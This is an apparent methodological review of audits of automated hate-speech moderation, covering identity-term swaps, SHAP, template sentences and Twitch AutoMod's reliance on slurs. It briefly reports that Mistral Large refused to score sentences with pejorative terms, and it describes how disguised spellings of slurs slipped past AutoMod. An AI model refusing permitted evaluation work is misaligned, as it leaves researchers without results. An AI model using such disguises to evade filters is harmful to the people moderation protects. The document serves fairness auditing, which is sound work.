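The auditors replaced terms for eight marginalized groups with terms for the corresponding dominant group. They used 25,738 pairs of short template sentences, such as "Being gay is great", and 9,190 pairs based on posts in HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores the most in every service and in both sets of sentences. The average CTF score was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". The effects for Black people and women were small, and terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white". Amazon's service had the largest differences for Muslims and Jews, but these differences disappeared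 in hateful sentences. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

The auditors expected to find a large difference for Muslims in Google's service, because it wrongly flagged so much harmless text about them, but they did not. They suggest that other words in those texts may have caused the errors. The errors may instead come from the service scoring religion as a topic. Google returns scores for "religion & belief", "finance" and "firearms & weapons" alongside those for insults and toxicity. If any of these topic scores counted toward the maximum, a harmless sentence about Muslims would get a high score, and so would the same sentence about Christians. The words that SHAP ranked highest in Google's false positives fit this explanation, since they include "hindu", "mormon", "christians", "tax" and "weapon". However, the auditors report that the false positive rate stayed high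 when they tried different sets of categories.

The choice of comparison group can hide reliance in a similar way. Averaged over the five services, "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31, "Being White is fun" 0.33 and "Being Asian is fun" 0.21. Replacing "Black" with "White" raises the score by only 0.02, which suggests almost no reliance on the word, while replacing it with "Asian" lowers the score by 0.10. A control sentence that names no group, such as "Being tall is fun", would help show whether "Black" and "White" both raise the score.

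The 9,190 pairs from real posts are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because annotators had labeled 85% of the posts hateful, and swaps are least reliable in hateful text. For Muslims, 97% of the 4,140 posts were labeled hateful, leaving about 124 harmless ones, and for Latino people there were only about 11 harmless posts. The source of the pairs is also unclear, because the workshop version reports the same number but says they came from MegaSpeech, a partly machine-written dataset.

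### What SHAP adds to the swaps

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services frequently rely on identity terms "such as 'black'" to predict hate speech. Much of their evidence comes from SHAP, which they ran on texts each service had misclassified. Terms such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to false positives.

SHAP replaced the removed words with "mask" in square brackets. Nothing indicates that developers trained the services to handle this marker, and a service could treat it as ordinary text. The ToxiGen sentences average only 18 words, so a few markers make up a large part of the input. The experiments on masking showed that a classifier's output on such text can be erratic. SHAP's lists of influential words contain some signs of this, including fragments such as "ple" and "unce" and, in one of OpenAI's lists, "penguin".

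The selection of texts is also a problem because ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups, so its false positives will usually mention such a group. Running SHAP on harmless statements that the services classified correctly would show whether the same terms had less influence in those statements.

The auditors also read 928 false positives and sorted them by cause. They attributed between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) to an identity term in a neutral sentence. They looked at the SHAP scores while sorting, so these percentages are not a separate check on those scores.

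The swaps are a better check because they keep sentences whole and use no mask markers. They confirm that "gay" raises the scores, and that terms for Muslims and Jews do so in Amazon's service. They support the example of "black" much less, because the differences were small, although the comparison with "white" may have hidden some of the effect. The masks therefore cast more doubt on SHAP's ranking of words than on the general finding that the services rely on some identity terms. Neither method shows how many false positives those terms cause, since the swap results are average score differences rather than verdicts.

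### Slurs and Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch, a live-streaming platform, gives streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds back chat messages. AutoMod returns no scores, so for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) had to observe it in operation. They set up streams that only they could see. One bot posted messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices about held messages. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, although they stayed within its rate limits, and the researchers had to create about 30 accounts.

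Some messages appeared in neither the chat nor the notices. Most contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that a separate filter removed them before AutoMod saw them. The audit therefore measures Twitch's whole system for filtering chat, and an outsider can't fully separate the system's parts.

Shukla and colleagues sent over 107,000 messages from four datasets, with AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting:

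| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |

AutoMod let through up to 94% of hateful messages. On DynaHate, it blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so its decisions did not help identify which messages were hateful.

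The researchers took 110 hateful messages from SBIC that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the name of each group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then blocked all 110, which suggests that it was reacting to the slurs. The correct verdict had not changed, because the messages were already hateful before the edit. There was no control edit, such as inserting a rare but harmless word, but strange wording is unlikely to explain a change from 0 to 110. A simple list of banned words would also have blocked all 110, so the result does not require a sophisticated model.

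This test shows that adding a slur is enough to get a message blocked. To test whether a slur is also necessary, the researchers had GPT-4o disguise 50 sensitive words and phrases with added spaces, punctuation or altered spelling. AutoMod blocked every message with the normal spelling, but only 4% with some of the disguises. It still recognized some very common slurs in almost every disguised form. These edits are realistic because people write this way to get past filters.

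GPT-4o wrote educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs, and AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear. Because the phrases were hand-picked, these figures are not a false positive rate. Across the four datasets, AutoMod blocked 16% of harmless messages.

The researchers also tested whether earlier messages affect the verdict. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent alone and the same 35 when harmless messages came between them. This suggests that its verdicts have little random variation, which makes it easier to attribute a changed verdict to an edit. It is weaker evidence that AutoMod does not use earlier messages, because unrelated messages would not change the correct verdict. A better test would send a reply such as "they all deserve it"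 after two different messages, only one of which makes the reply hateful.

### The same sentences about 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes built 958,500 hateful sentences rather than using existing datasets. Each sentence combines "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call for hostility or harm. Each group appears in the same 7,668 sentences, so the difference between two groups' average scores is the average effect of swapping one name for the other.

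They tested seven systems, including Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and general-purpose language models prompted to detect hate speech. The table compares two of the groups for the six systems with published scores for both. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
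| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

OpenAI's moderation service relied far more on which of these groups the sentence named. That isn't necessarily a fault, because OpenAI's hate category covers attacks on people for their religion but not for being "woke". Under Perspective's definition of toxicity, the choice of group should make little difference.

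Fasching and Lelkes emphasize the differences between systems, such as the 0.526 gap between Mistral's and OpenAI's scores for "woke people". These differences are harder to interpret because the scores are on different scales. Under the thresholds Fasching and Lelkes inferred, OpenAI would flag a text that scores 0.5 and Mistral would pass it, so comparing verdicts would be fairer than comparing scores.

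For the language models, the researchers also estimated a separate threshold for each group from the models' scores and yes-or-no verdicts. Claude's threshold for some slurs was close to zero. But if a model flags nearly every sentence with a slur, few unflagged sentences are left for estimating the threshold, so a value near zero may be an artifact of the curve fitting. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with pejorative terms, so its results for the most offensive terms are incomplete.

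Fasching and Lelkes also built positive and neutral sentences. Positive sentences without slurs had average scores below 0.02 in most systems and about 0.1 in Perspective and Mistral's moderation service. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99. They discuss this result under false positives, but many policies prohibit praise for hate groups, so the high score may be correct.

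The systems disagreed most about positive sentences on "alt-right members", which Mistral's service scored 0.957 and GPT-4o 0.000. Claude scored positive sentences that used anti-Black slurs between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Not all automated moderators, then, rely on slurs as strongly as AutoMod does. There are no human labels to show which treatment people would prefer, but Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the researchers are now comparing the systems' results with human judgments.

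### Natural text, templates and swaps as evidence

Natural text is the best source for error rates because it contains the slang, spelling and topics found in the posts a service moderates, but it is weak evidence of what the service relies on. If a service makes more mistakes on posts about Muslims than on posts about women, the posts about Muslims may be harder to classify.

Templates solve that problem by giving every group the same sentences, but they cover very little of the language. The 7,668 sentences per group in the audit by Fasching and Lelkes reuse the same few dozen hateful phrases, so they provide far less independent evidence than 7,668 unrelated sentences would. Few people post sentences in that form, and an average score over them does not estimate how often a service errs on real posts.

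Swapping words in a real post leaves the rest of it unchanged, and comes closest to answering the question a person might ask about a removed post. These swaps need a check for asymmetric pairs, and their results apply only to posts similar to those tested. *Double Perturbation* (2021) demonstrates this second limit with a test set built so that ordinary swaps showed almost no bias. When the researchers made small changes to each sentence, up to three, before swapping the words, a clear bias appeared, in line with the bias on the full test set. For "actor" and "actress", the direction of the difference also changed.

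An audit can combine all three methods. Error rates on natural text show which groups' posts a service handles badly, and swapping out the group's name in the harmless posts shows whether the name causes the errors. Templates can cover groups that the collected posts rarely mention. If the error rates and swap results conflict, as they did for Google, the auditor should look for a cause that both versions of the text share.

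The published results describe services as they were in 2024 and early 2025. Fasching and Lelkes tested a newer OpenAI model than Hartmann and colleagues did, and companies have since replaced several of the language models that Fasching and Lelkes compared. Auditors will be unable to retest Perspective once Jigsaw closes it. Later auditors can measure changes in the remaining services only by resending the same texts, so auditors should publish every edited pair with its scores and query date.
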